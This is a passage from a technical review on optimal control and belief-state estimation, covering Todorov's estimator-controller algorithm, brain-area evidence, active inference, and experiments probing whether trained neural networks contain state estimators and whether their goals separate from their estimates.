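With a noisy actuator, a worse sensor makes the controller act more gently, because the errors caused by its actions are harder to detect. A larger penalty on effort lowers the filter gain, because smaller actions make the predictions more reliable. Both effects are small here, but neither occurs in the standard LQG problem.

The two gains now depend on each other, so an engineer can't calculate either one first. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, solves this by alternating between them, starting with a filter such as the ordinary Kalman filter. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the movement to find the best control law for that filter, then forwards from the beginning to find the best filter for that control law, and repeats. No step can raise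 the expected cost, so the process converges on a filter and a control law that are each the best for the other.

Todorov chose the filter for its effect on the total cost rather than for its accuracy, but the penalty for an error cancels out of the formula for the filter gain. The goal affects the filter only through the size of the commands and movements. If the filter recalculates its gain after every command, it needs the size of that command but not the goal behind it. So when only the muscles have noise of this kind, the estimator can still work without the cost function, although the control law has to account for the estimator.

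Noise that grows with the command also explains why people's slower movements end more accurately. Todorov's simulations of a 10 cm reach showed the same pattern. When he replaced the noise with constant noise of the same average size, slower movements became less accurate.

However, the algorithm assumes that the estimate is unbiased. In *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* (2024), Damiani, Anzai and colleagues found that this assumption fails in the original derivation, whose noise model also includes noise inside the brain's estimate. They propose an improved algorithm.

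### From equations to brain areas

Shadmehr and Krakauer assigned the parts of this theory to brain regions. In their scheme, the cerebellum predicts the sensory results of commands, and the parietal cortex combines those predictions with actual sensation. The basal ganglia assess costs and rewards, and the motor and premotor cortex apply the control law. These parts are not independent even in theory, because the scheme uses Todorov's equations, in which the control gains depend on the noise and the filter.

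The evidence for the cerebellum's role in prediction is fairly direct. One study tested HK, a patient born without a cerebellum. When somebody dropped a ball into a basket she was holding, she tightened her grip about a tenth of a second after the impact, as healthy people do. When healthy people drop the ball themselves, they tighten their grip before the impact, but HK still tightened hers only afterward.

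She is a single patient with a very unusual brain, and the test can't show whether she failed to predict the impact or failed to act on a prediction. A study of healthy volunteers helps with the first problem. It used a magnetic pulse to disrupt the cerebellum while people were slowly moving an arm and about to make a quick reach. Their reaching errors suggested that the brain had used an estimate of the hand's position that was about 140 milliseconds out of date. *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model* (Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) reviews physiological, behavioural and anatomical evidence that also supports a predictive role for the cerebellum.

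The clearest case for the parietal cortex is a patient called PJ, who had a cyst pressing on the upper part of it. When she couldn't see her right arm, she became less and less sure where it was, until she felt it had disappeared. With vision, she reached accurately. In monkeys, damage to the upper parietal cortex impaired reaching in the dark but not in the light, while damage to the lower part impaired reaching to visual targets in the light but not reaching in the dark. Neurologists call such a pattern a *double dissociation*, and Shadmehr and Krakauer consider it the strongest evidence for separate subsystems. But here it separates two sources of information about the state, both of which are part of estimation.

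A study of imagined movement addresses the question more directly. The top speed at which healthy people can imagine tapping their fingers almost exactly matches their real top speed. Patients with damage to one side of the parietal cortex misjudged this speed for the opposite hand. A patient with damage to the motor cortex judged it correctly for both hands, although one hand had become much slower. This patient could therefore still predict the movement of the impaired hand.

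The basal ganglia are harder to interpret. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts these structures, move slowly. In one experiment they could make fast reaches as accurately as healthy people, but needed more attempts to make a given number of these reaches. Shadmehr and Krakauer propose that the disease makes the brain weigh effort more heavily relative to accuracy.

Slowness alone wouldn't establish this. In the LQG problem, the control gain also falls if the controller's model assumes a stronger actuator, so a patient who overestimated the strength of their own commands might move gently too. The patients' normal accuracy counts against a general failure of prediction. So does a finding about Huntington's disease, which also damages the basal ganglia. Huntington's patients learned to compensate for unfamiliar forces from a robot as well as healthy people did, whereas patients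 with cerebellar damage were severely impaired.

The basal ganglia also do not handle all information about reward. In a maze-like water task, rats had to find a platform that would hold them. Damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, slowed them down when a coloured flag marked the right platform, but not when the right platform was always in the same place. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, slowed them down when the location was fixed, but not when the flag marked the platform.

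The case that the motor cortex computes the control law is the weakest. Damage to the motor cortex, or to its connections to the spinal cord, causes weakness on the opposite side of the body. We would expect this if the motor cortex computed the control law, but also if it only passed on commands computed elsewhere. One group of stroke patients misjudged the force they needed to lift an object with their affected right hand. After a single lift with the left hand, they got it right with the right hand too, so muscle weakness can't have caused the original error. Shadmehr and Krakauer acknowledge that determining which step of the computation such strokes affect, if any, remains a significant challenge.

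Lesions are also unreliable evidence about whether parts of the brain are independent, because the rest of the brain adapts to the damage. Patients with cerebellar damage often reach slowly, which may be the best response to poor predictions rather than a fault in control, since poor predictions do most harm in fast movements. A fault in the estimator can therefore change the control law even if the two are in different parts of the brain.

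### Mixed signals

Haar and Donchin, in *A Revised Computational Neuroanatomy for Motor Control* (2020), keep the idea that the cerebellum predicts and the basal ganglia evaluate, but they reject the idea that signals pass through the regions in a single chain. Most areas of the cortex have their own loop through the basal ganglia and another through the cerebellum. Haar and Donchin therefore propose that each motor area carries out the whole scheme for a different aspect of behaviour.

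One proposal classifies brain areas by whether they represent a state or an action, and whether that state or action concerns the body or the task. For a driver, the position of the hands on the wheel is a body state, and turning the wheel is a body action. The car's position in its lane is a task state, and changing lanes is a task action. The proposal assigns body states to the somatosensory cortex, body actions to the motor cortex, task states to the posterior parietal cortex, and task actions to the premotor cortex.

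Recordings partly support this picture but also create problems for a strict division. In one experiment, before a cue appeared, neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys signalled whether the animal would have to reach towards the cue or away from it. In the 2008 scheme, this area estimates the state. The signal could mean that the estimator also represents the goal, but it could also be part of the state estimate, because the current rule of a task is a fact about the world that an animal has to keep track of.

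Other recordings show reward-related signals in the cerebellum. Haar and Donchin list several possible explanations, including that reward changes how an animal moves and the cerebellum responds to the movement. The cerebellum might also be predicting rewards. As with the tiger's payoff, predicting a reward requires knowing when it will come, which is different from wanting it. Conversely, the activity of some dopamine neurons in the basal ganglia follows the choice and vigour of movements instead of reward.

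In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain, made while the mice turned a wheel in response to images. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were widespread too. Information can reach an area that makes no use of it, so an area with movement-related activity doesn't necessarily help to choose the movement. For the same reason, finding a reward signal in an area is poor evidence that the animal's goal is stored there.

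Overall, the evidence favours partial specialisation. Damage to the cerebellum and damage to the basal ganglia cause different problems, which would be surprising if prediction and evaluation were spread evenly over the brain. But none of these experiments changed an animal's goal and showed that its estimator stayed the same, or replaced one part without affecting the other. The mathematical models don't help much either. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers think different brain regions carry out control, but that the usual optimal control models don't explicitly include this.

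### Commands or predictions?

Some neuroscientists reject the division between estimator and control law. Karl Friston, who developed active inference, argued in his 2011 paper *What Is Optimal about Motor Control?* that the brain needs neither motor commands in the usual sense nor a separate cost function. On his account, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the sensory signals that should come from the muscles. If a person's elbow is at 120 degrees and the prediction corresponds to 90, reflexes contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction.

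The goal then takes the form of a belief about what will happen. *What is value* shows how such prior beliefs can replace cost functions. In a simple case, a cost $c(x)$ becomes a belief with probabilities proportional to $e^{-c(x)}$. If the cost of stopping $d$ centimetres from a cup is $d^2/2$, the belief is a bell curve centred on the cup with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Multiplying the cost by four narrows the standard deviation to 0.5 cm.

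*Embodied skillful performance* traces the picture of separate perceptual and motor modules back to the separation principle. According to *A Vexing Question in Motor Control*, optimal control fits data very well, but the modeller has to guess the brain's cost function, and it is hard to explain how neurons could carry out the numerical optimisation.

Optimal control theorists have a partial answer to the second complaint. Shadmehr and Krakauer agree that a theory explains little if its users can adjust the cost function until it fits, so they recommend specifying the function before an experiment or estimating it from data. Diedrichsen came close to doing this. He fitted his model to movements in which each hand had its own cursor, then changed only the term for the cursor's position and predicted what people would do with one cursor. The same difficulty applies to active-inference models,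 since somebody has to specify their prior beliefs.

Critics of the claim that no separate cost is needed can reply that a belief about reaching the cup contains the same information as a cost for missing it. Getting the person to reach for a glass instead would require changing that belief. The relevant disagreement is about where this information is stored. If Friston is right, it is in the model that generates predictions, and changing the goal changes the agent's expectations about its own body. The agent may then need a wrong estimate to move at all, as in Baltieri and Buckley's simulation.

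An experiment could in principle test this by checking whether the brain's estimate of the hand's position shifts towards the target. A shift would not be decisive, because a forward model also predicts that the hand is about to move towards the target, and a risk-averse controller also has a biased estimate.

The two camps agree more about anatomy than about what the signals mean. *The computational neurology of movement under active inference* describes the basal ganglia as evaluating alternative plans, and Palacios, Chadderton and colleagues (2024) propose in *Cerebellar state estimation enables resilient coupling across behavioural domains* that the cerebellum estimates how states interact. The camps differ on what dopamine signals, for example. Some researchers have proposed that it encodes precision, the weight a prediction error should get, as *Active inference with reusable state-dependent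 value profiles* recounts. Others have modelled its background level as a signal of the average reward, which sets how vigorously an animal acts. The slowness of Parkinson's patients could fit either account.

### Fitting beliefs and preferences together

If preferences and beliefs both shape behaviour, a researcher has to work out what both are before looking for either in the brain. Suppose two birds visit a feeder that somebody refills at unpredictable times. Each bird flies there as soon as the chance of finding food exceeds the effort of the flight, measured as a fraction of a meal's value. The first bird assumes a 20% chance of a refill every hour, and its effort is 0.55. The second assumes a 10% chance, and its effort is 0.30. Both wait four hours after emptying the feeder, because by then the first bird puts the chance of food at 59% and the second puts it at 34%.

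As with Ann's and Ben's controllers, nobody could tell the two birds apart by their waiting times. But suppose both birds have learned that there is food half the time when a lamp comes on. When it does, the second bird sets off at once and the first stays where it is. An observer can therefore separate the birds' preferences from their beliefs by using evidence that means the same thing to both.

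*Inverse rational control*, which Wu and colleagues described in *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (2020), makes this kind of inference systematically. It models the animal as solving a POMDP, with adjustable parameters for the animal's assumptions about the world and for its rewards and costs. It then searches for the parameter values that make the animal's recorded actions most probable, given what the animal observed. The animal's assumptions may be wrong, but the method requires it to act rationally on them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't derive this requirement from behaviour alone.

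The fitted model estimates what the animal believed at each moment. Researchers can then check whether neural activity contains that belief, changes over time as the belief should, and predicts the next action. Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that foraged for food with mistaken assumptions. It recovered the agents' assumptions and rewards, and it found the corresponding dynamics in their simulated neural activity. The method can therefore work when its own assumptions hold, but it is less certain that they hold in a real brain.

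*Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* infers directly from a network's neural responses what the network is optimising. The method still has to assume a form for the reward, and the paper compares the results under three different assumptions.

Beliefs are easier to find in neural activity than preferences. An animal's belief about the feeder changes during a session, so a researcher can look for neurons whose activity changes with it. Its dislike of flying may stay the same all day, and then no change in the recording will correspond to it. To find that preference, the researcher would have to change what the animal wants while keeping its beliefs the same, and see which activity changes.

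## Do trained networks contain a state estimator?

Beliefs are easier to look for in an artificial network than in a brain. Researchers can record every unit and, if the task is small enough, calculate exactly what an ideal observer would believe after each observation. They usually train a network on such a task, calculate the ideal observer's belief state for many histories, and measure how much of it is present in the network's internal activity.

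One measure uses a *probe*, a simple function fitted to predict the belief from the network's activity. A linear probe has the form $b \approx Wa + c$, where $a$ lists the units' activities, $b$ is the belief, and $W$ and $c$ are fitted. Its score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in beliefs that the probe reproduces, ideally on data it wasn't fitted to. The alternative is to estimate the mutual information between activity and belief, which captures any dependence between the two, including dependence too complicated for a linear probe.

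### Readable is not the same as used

Both measures can give a perfect score to a device that estimates nothing. Suppose a machine in the tiger problem just records the sounds it hears. Each sound from the left adds 1.73 to the log-odds that the tiger is on the left (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities), and each sound from the right subtracts 1.73. A linear probe can compute the log-odds exactly by adding these up, but then the probe does the estimating, not the machine. The mutual information between the recording and the belief is also at its maximum, because the sounds determine the belief.

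LQG tasks are especially prone to this problem because a Kalman filter's estimate is a weighted sum of past readings and actions. In the one-variable system with all weights and noise variances equal to 1, the latest reading alone explains 98% of the variance of the Kalman estimate while the optimal controller is running. A network with no memory could therefore be mistaken for a Kalman filter. If the effort weight and the measurement noise variance are both 100, the controller acts gently and the estimate depends on a much longer history, so the latest reading explains only 36%. Comparing a trained network with a Kalman filter is more informative in this second case.

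A useful control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, its score on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned.

An *intervention* can test whether a network uses the information. The researcher changes the network's activity so that the probe reads a different belief, then lets the network continue. Suppose a network in the tiger problem has heard one sound from the left, and the probe reads a belief of 0.85. If the researcher raises this to 0.97, the network should open the right-hand door instead of listening again. If the researcher makes it listen anyway and the next sound comes from the right, the belief should fall back to 0.85. Opening the door would show that the belief affects the action, and the return to 0.85 would show that later updates build on it. A failed intervention is harder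 to interpret, because the edit may have produced activity that never occurs normally.

The experiments described below mostly read beliefs from activity without editing them.

### Networks trained to predict

Which information is useful for a network to store depends on its training objective. A network trained only on reward can discard whatever doesn't affect reward, as the robot could discard the pictures on the television. If a network is trained to predict its camera images, it is useful to store anything that affects future images, such as the time on a wall clock that it will pass again.

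In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks on recordings of an agent that moved at random and received no reward. They trained some networks to predict the next image and others to distinguish a true future image, up to 30 steps ahead, from a randomly chosen one. They then trained a separate probe to estimate the agent's position from the network's activity.

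In a simple grid world, the agent could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. In one episode, the top wall came into view at step 32, and the probe's prediction narrowed to three neighbouring positions. It narrowed to one position 20 steps later. In a 3D environment, the agent started in one of two parallel corridors and couldn't tell which until it was near the exit. Until then, the probe's prediction was split between the two corridors.

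A probe will split its prediction evenly between the corridors whenever the activity contains no information about which one the agent is in, so this result doesn't prove that the network had stored a probability of one half for each. A stricter test would compare the activity with the exact probabilities an ideal observer would have.

The networks also lost information that an ideal predictor would keep. When the researchers placed two objects in a small room, the probe could locate them only while they were in view, even though the agent might see them again after turning around. When the researchers changed the objects so that touching one sent the agent back to its starting point, the networks kept track of them even when they were out of view. For the networks that predicted 30 steps ahead and received the agent's planned actions, the probe's error measure fell from 0.164 to 0.086. The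 objects were equally visible in both versions, but in the second they had a much larger effect on what the agent saw next. So these networks kept only the information that made a large difference to their predictions.

Guo and colleagues also found that a probe can succeed without using information from the network. In a room where the objects were always in the same places, the probe located them accurately, probably because it had memorised those places.

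Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, compared activity inside transformers with exact beliefs about the hidden state of a sequence's source. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, can look back at all the earlier symbols in a sequence. The team generated sequences from sources with three to five hidden states and trained each transformer to predict the next symbol.

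It isn't obvious that this training should produce a full belief, because two different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Ann has just started listening, so she gives each point in the cycle a probability of one third. Ben has heard only a 1 and then a 0, so he knows that the next symbol is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both of them expect a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. But if the next symbol is 0, Ben knows that a 1 must follow, while Ann gives it a probability of only two thirds. A network that represented both beliefs in the same way could predict the next symbol just as well, but it would predict the one after that less accurately.

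In one experiment, the source had three hidden states, so each belief was a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs formed a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a plane within the transformer's 64-dimensional activity that closely reproduced this fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%, while a probe fitted to shuffled beliefs that no longer matched the sequences mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

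With this source, beliefs that are far apart also lead to different next-symbol predictions, so the pattern could reflect the predictions alone. A second source produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the transformer's activity matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, while distances between next-symbol predictions gave only 0.31. No single layer contained the whole belief, so the probe had to combine the activity of all layers.

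Shai and colleagues report two later results from a research competition. One participant found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the transformer design. Another set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the source with 36 beliefs perfectly, although a linear probe could not read the beliefs from it. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a linear code, though training tends to find one, and a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network has no belief.

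This is good evidence that a network trained to predict can contain an accurate belief, at least in a small world. It is weaker evidence that the network contains an estimator. A Kalman filter updates its previous estimate, but a transformer has access to all the earlier symbols and might compute each belief from scratch. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updating. They also point out that in a setting like natural language, a full belief would have more dimensions than the network's activity, so the network could store only a compressed version.

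### Matching an ideal learner

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues had earlier compared networks with ideal observers in tasks that require learning (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020). In *meta-training*, every episode presents a new task from the same family, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with a new, unknown bias. The network's weights are fixed during the episode, so the network has to store what it learns about the coin in its internal activity. An ideal observer only needs to remember how many heads and tails it has seen.

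The study covered ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which a network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents. To compare their internal workings, the researchers fitted one function that converted the network's activity into the ideal agent's memory, and another that did the reverse. They then checked whether the converted memories produced the right outputs.

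Converting the network's activity into the ideal agent's memory worked well. The reverse conversion was less reliable, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give an ideal observer the same counts, but they can leave a network in different states. Converting the ideal agent's memory into network activity and reading the output is close to an intervention, so its partial failure is a reason to be cautious about how closely the two mechanisms match.

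In the slot-machine tasks, a function could often recover the ideal agent's memory about as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a *reservoir effect*. A large random network responds differently to almost every history, so its activity preserves the history, like the recording of sounds in the tiger problem.

The slot-machine task also can't show whether reward training favours a general model of the world, because the only unknown facts in it are how often each machine pays out, and those are facts about reward.

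The match with ideal Bayesian agents also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training procedure and obtained agents that were sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. An ideal agent that maximises its average reward is neutral towards both. This sensitivity could come from a biased estimate, like that of a risk-averse controller, or from an ordinary estimate with a cautious control law.

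### Networks trained on reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a network trained only to predict future reward could acquire a belief. They simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and received a liquid reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In a harder version, one trial in ten had no reward, so a long wait after an odour could mean that the reward was late or that none was coming.

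The network was trained to estimate a single number, the expected discounted reward, but training also made its activity more like an ideal observer's belief, which covers 25 states in this task.

| | $R^2$ before training | $R^2$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Every odour followed by a reward | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| One reward in ten omitted | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Before training, these 50-unit networks already had more than half of their final score, and some random networks predicted reward nearly as well as the trained ones once the researchers fitted an output to them. Trained networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, but a linear probe recovered much less of the belief from them. So accurate reward prediction doesn't require a complete belief, and a probe can recover a belief even from a network that never learned the task.

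The trained networks differed most reliably from the random ones in how their activity changed over time. In the harder task, the latest possible reward comes 14 time steps after the odour. If nothing has happened by then, an ideal observer concludes that the trial is over. The trained networks' activity mostly returned to its resting pattern around then, while the activity of the random networks that predicted reward best took about 200 steps to return. In the easier task, a reward always came, so networks did not have to detect that a trial had ended without one. The networks trained on this task all took longer to return to rest than those trained on the harder one.

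Hennig and colleagues therefore provide better evidence for a learned updating process than a probe alone could. But their networks took no actions, and everything in the environment was relevant to reward.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) had already studied networks that choose actions. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each available action, and measured the mutual information between the networks' activity and belief as training progressed. In one task, the agent saw a sign at the start of a long corridor and had to remember it to turn toward the treasure at the end.

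With a corridor of 50 steps, specifying the agent's position and the side the treasure is on takes 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between reward and information about the belief was 0.82. It was 0.55 in a version where 30% of moves went in a random direction, which kept the agent from being certain of its position.

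The sign carries only one bit, but the networks were trained to estimate the value of future rewards, which takes more information. Later rewards counted for less, so the treasure, worth 4 at the end of the corridor, was worth only about 1.5 from 50 steps away. A network can't estimate these values accurately without tracking its position. Training a network to estimate value can therefore preserve information that the best policy doesn't need. Lambrechts and colleagues expected similar results from other reinforcement learning methods but did not test them.

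### What happens to irrelevant variables?

Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the original task or its reward. The agent received noisy readings of these variables alongside its usual observations, so a network trained to predict the readings would have needed to track the variables.

During reward training, the network's activity came to carry more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy, both in the corridor task and in a second task, where the agent climbed a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. But some irrelevant information remained. With four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the activity still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about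 them.

Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the networks "only focus on the relevant part of the belief", but their measurements support only a gradual shift of focus towards it. The reason for the shift is less clear, since nothing in the objective directly penalizes remembering irrelevant information. Leftover activity from the irrelevant readings may have disturbed the value estimates, so that damping it improved them slightly. The networks also had limited capacity, which favours relevant variables.

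Mutual information has a drawback here too, because it includes information that later parts of the network may be unable to use. Even a random network contains information about most of its inputs. The remaining information about the drifting variables could be an estimate that the network maintains, or it could just be left over from recent readings. A researcher could test this by checking whether the network's activity predicts these variables better than the latest few readings do.

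There is fairly good evidence that networks trained on reward acquire information about states that affect reward. The evidence that they lose information about other states is limited to partial losses in small tasks. Guo and colleagues' networks were trained to predict, yet they forgot objects that would have helped them do so. These results are hard to compare because they come from different environments, networks and measures. A direct test would train the same network on the same stream of observations, once to predict it and once to earn reward, and compare what each version remembered.

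### Does reward alone produce a good belief?

A network trained on reward may not pick up information even when it affects reward. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, separated this problem from estimation by using a fixed program to give the agent a belief. The belief was a set of weighted guesses about the hidden state. An *encoder* network compressed these guesses into a short list of numbers, which a second network used to choose actions.

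In some runs, the encoder learned from reward alone, together with the rest of the agent. In others, it first learned to reconstruct the whole belief, or to predict a quantity that mattered for the task, and then stayed fixed while the rest of the agent learned from reward. The table gives the results for an encoder that can compare the guesses with one another.

| Task | Reward alone | Trained first to reconstruct the belief | Trained first on a task-relevant quantity |
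|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a hidden whole number | 22% | 62% | 87% |
| Visit all five radio beacons | 21% | 87% | 100% |
| Go to the beacon that transmits least often | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Go to the beacon with the most scattered signals | 11% | 13% | 91% |
| Find and tag a moving, mostly hidden target | 43% | 40% | 36% |

The figures are success rates, except in the row for visiting all five beacons, which gives the share of beacons visited. In that task, the encoder had enough capacity, because the same design worked well after learning to reconstruct the belief. Reward alone was too weak or indirect a signal for it to learn what it needed. Some other encoders did much better. One that summarised each guess separately and combined the results visited 98% of the beacons after training on reward alone. But no encoder trained on reward alone found the least active beacon more than 21% of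 the time.

Gupta and colleagues gave their agents a belief, and the agents often failed to use it. The researchers did not test whether reward can teach a network the harder task of forming a belief from raw observations. If a probe can't find a relevant variable in a network trained on reward, the network may not have learned to extract it.

Reconstructing the belief was not always enough either. The third and fourth tasks require comparing clusters of guesses, and an encoder can reproduce the clusters without making them easy for the rest of the agent to compare. Training on a task-relevant quantity solved this, but it could also hurt performance. For the hidden target, that quantity was the target's position, and an encoder trained to give one best guess may discard the uncertainty the agent needs to search well.

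The most successful encoders for the beacon tasks had also learned part of the goal, because the researchers had trained them to identify the agent's target beacon before any training on reward. An encoder that had learned to find the least active beacon would probably need retraining if the goal changed to finding the most scattered one. The encoder that only reconstructed the belief did not favor any beacon, but agents using it reached the right one only 13% of the time.

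## What changes inside a network when only its reward changes?

An encoder that has learned to detect one particular beacon contains part of the network's goal. To find out how common this is, researchers can train several networks in the same environment on different rewards and compare them. If the networks are factored, meaning that goals are separate from estimates, their estimators should match and only the parts that use the estimates should differ, whereas entangled networks should differ throughout.

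*A Computational Theory of Learning Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior with Place Cells* (2022) describes a simulated rat that explores a maze and stores a map of it. When the goal moves, the map keeps its structure, and the rat finds the new goal without exploring again. But the model separates the map from the goal by design, so the result doesn't show that training would separate them.

The LQG problem makes the prediction more precise. In the one-variable system, raising the effort weight changes the control gain $K$ but not the filter gain $L$. A researcher could still conclude, wrongly, that the estimator had changed. The filter has to predict the effect of the latest action, and a network that doesn't receive this action as an input has to build the control law into its memory:

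$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = (1-K)(1-L)\,\hat{x}_k + Ly_{k+1}.$$

If the network doesn't receive its last action, its update multiplies the old estimate by 0.146 when the effort weight is 1 and by 0.233 when it is 4. With that action as an input, it can use the ordinary filter update, which doesn't contain the control gain $K$. The experiment should therefore give every network its own actions as inputs.

### Ways to compare two networks

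Two networks may store the same information in different mixtures of units, so researchers can't just compare them unit by unit. *Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by recording how similar a network's activity is for every pair of states, then comparing these patterns of similarity across networks (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*).

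*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, reduces a comparison of this kind to one number. Let $X$ be a matrix of the first network's activity, with a row for each state and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network. After subtracting the mean of each column, the simplest version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

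where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activity differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other. *Procrustes alignment* instead rotates one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.

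Both scores depend heavily on how strongly each network represents each variable. Suppose two robots' networks each store two of three independent variables. Both store the robot's position, but the first also stores its battery charge and the second stores the colour of a lamp, because their rewards depend on these. The Procrustes score in the table is 1 minus half the squared distance between the two networks' representations after the best rotation, with each network's total variance scaled to 1.

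| Strength of position relative to the other variable | CKA | Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as strong | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Equally strong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One third as strong | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The networks share exactly one of their two variables in every row, so CKA can be 0.99 even when they differ in a way that matters for the goal, and 0.01 even when they share an estimate of position. CKA also doesn't show whether the goal has its own part of the network. The heater that stored the sum and difference of its estimate and setpoint would get a perfect score against the one that stored them separately.

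*Stitching* tests whether one network can use another's information. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a simple fitted map, and measures how well the hybrid performs. In the example, the hybrid would fail if the later layers needed the colour of the lamp. Success is harder to interpret, because a flexible map might do some of the computation that the early layers didn't, and early layers that pass on most of the raw image can make a good hybrid without estimating anything.

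A *crosscoder* learns a single list of features that describes the activity of two models, and researchers can use it to find features that only one model has. Ideally, it would list position as shared and the battery and lamp as each unique to one model. It can miss anything that its features don't capture. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that found methodological problems with this use of crosscoders.

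### Other reasons for a difference

Two networks trained on the same reward can still differ a great deal. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained networks to drive a simulated racing car from images. When they joined the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of another that had the same task and differed only in its random seed, the average score fell from 829 to 175. Researchers therefore need to compare the differences between networks trained on different rewards with the differences between networks trained from different seeds.

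Researchers comparing networks also need to know what score unrelated networks would get. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that two agents' outputs can look very similar just because they share a format. It recommends a measure that finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each of $m$ samples in each agent's outputs, then calculates the fraction of neighbours the two lists share. The chance level is $k/(m-1)$, or 10% for 10 neighbours among 101 samples.

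The reward also affects what data a network learns from. In one task in *Breaking Habits* (2025), an agent's routes became more predictable during training, so its data became less varied. Researchers can test all the networks on the same recorded observations and actions, but the networks will still have learned from different data. To remove that difference, researchers can train the networks on the same recordings and change only the rewards attached to them. This isolates the reward's direct effect, whereas the results of ordinary training also include the effect of learning from different data.

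The learning algorithm has to stay the same as well. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks with almost identical architectures to solve the same maze. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The DQN network had similar activity for positions that played equivalent roles in the maze, even if they required different moves. The PPO network had similar activity for positions that required the same move. Only 5% of the pairs that required the same move also played equivalent roles, so overlap between the two groupings can't explain the PPO result. A third algorithm, which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO, gave results like DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

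If the networks are copies of one pretrained model, they start out identical, so it isn't surprising if they are still similar after a little more training. In that case, researchers should measure how far each copy has moved from the start and check whether the directions of movement differ more between copies with different rewards than between copies with the same reward.

### A full design

*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) provides a small design that such an experiment could follow. It trains three networks for each combination of two ways of assigning reward to a team of agents and two kinds of observation.

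To test for separation, researchers could combine two rewards with two versions of the environment's dynamics and train ten seeds of each, for a total of 40 networks. In each environment there would be 45 pairs of networks for each reward and 100 pairs with different rewards, although pairs that share a network aren't independent. For a factored network, the predictions are:

| What differs between two networks | Estimator, after alignment | Control law |
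|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Same | Same |
| Seed and reward | Same | Different |
| Seed and dynamics | Different | Different |

Changing the dynamics tests whether the comparison can detect a different estimator. Finding no difference between rewards means little unless the comparison passes this test. If it passes and the estimators differ more between rewards than between seeds, the goal has affected estimation.

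The one-variable LQG system would be a poor choice if this experiment also varied sensor noise, because networks trained for different effort weights and noise levels could learn the same policy, as Ann's and Ben's controllers did.

### Results so far

Few published studies seem to have changed only the reward and then compared the networks' internal structure. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) may come closest, with a later experiment on the racing car. The standard reward favours fast driving, because the car earns points for progress and loses a few at every step. The "slow" version removes that penalty and deducts 100 points if the car's speed exceeds 35.

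Ricciardi and colleagues connected early layers, apparently trained with the standard reward, to later layers trained with either reward. They fitted a linear map with an offset between the two networks, using pairs of matching images. The scores for intact networks come from their earlier paper.

| Reward used to train the later layers | Joined directly | Joined through a fitted map | Intact network |
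|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, different seed | 175 | 822 | 829 |
| Slow | 148 | 764 | 996 |

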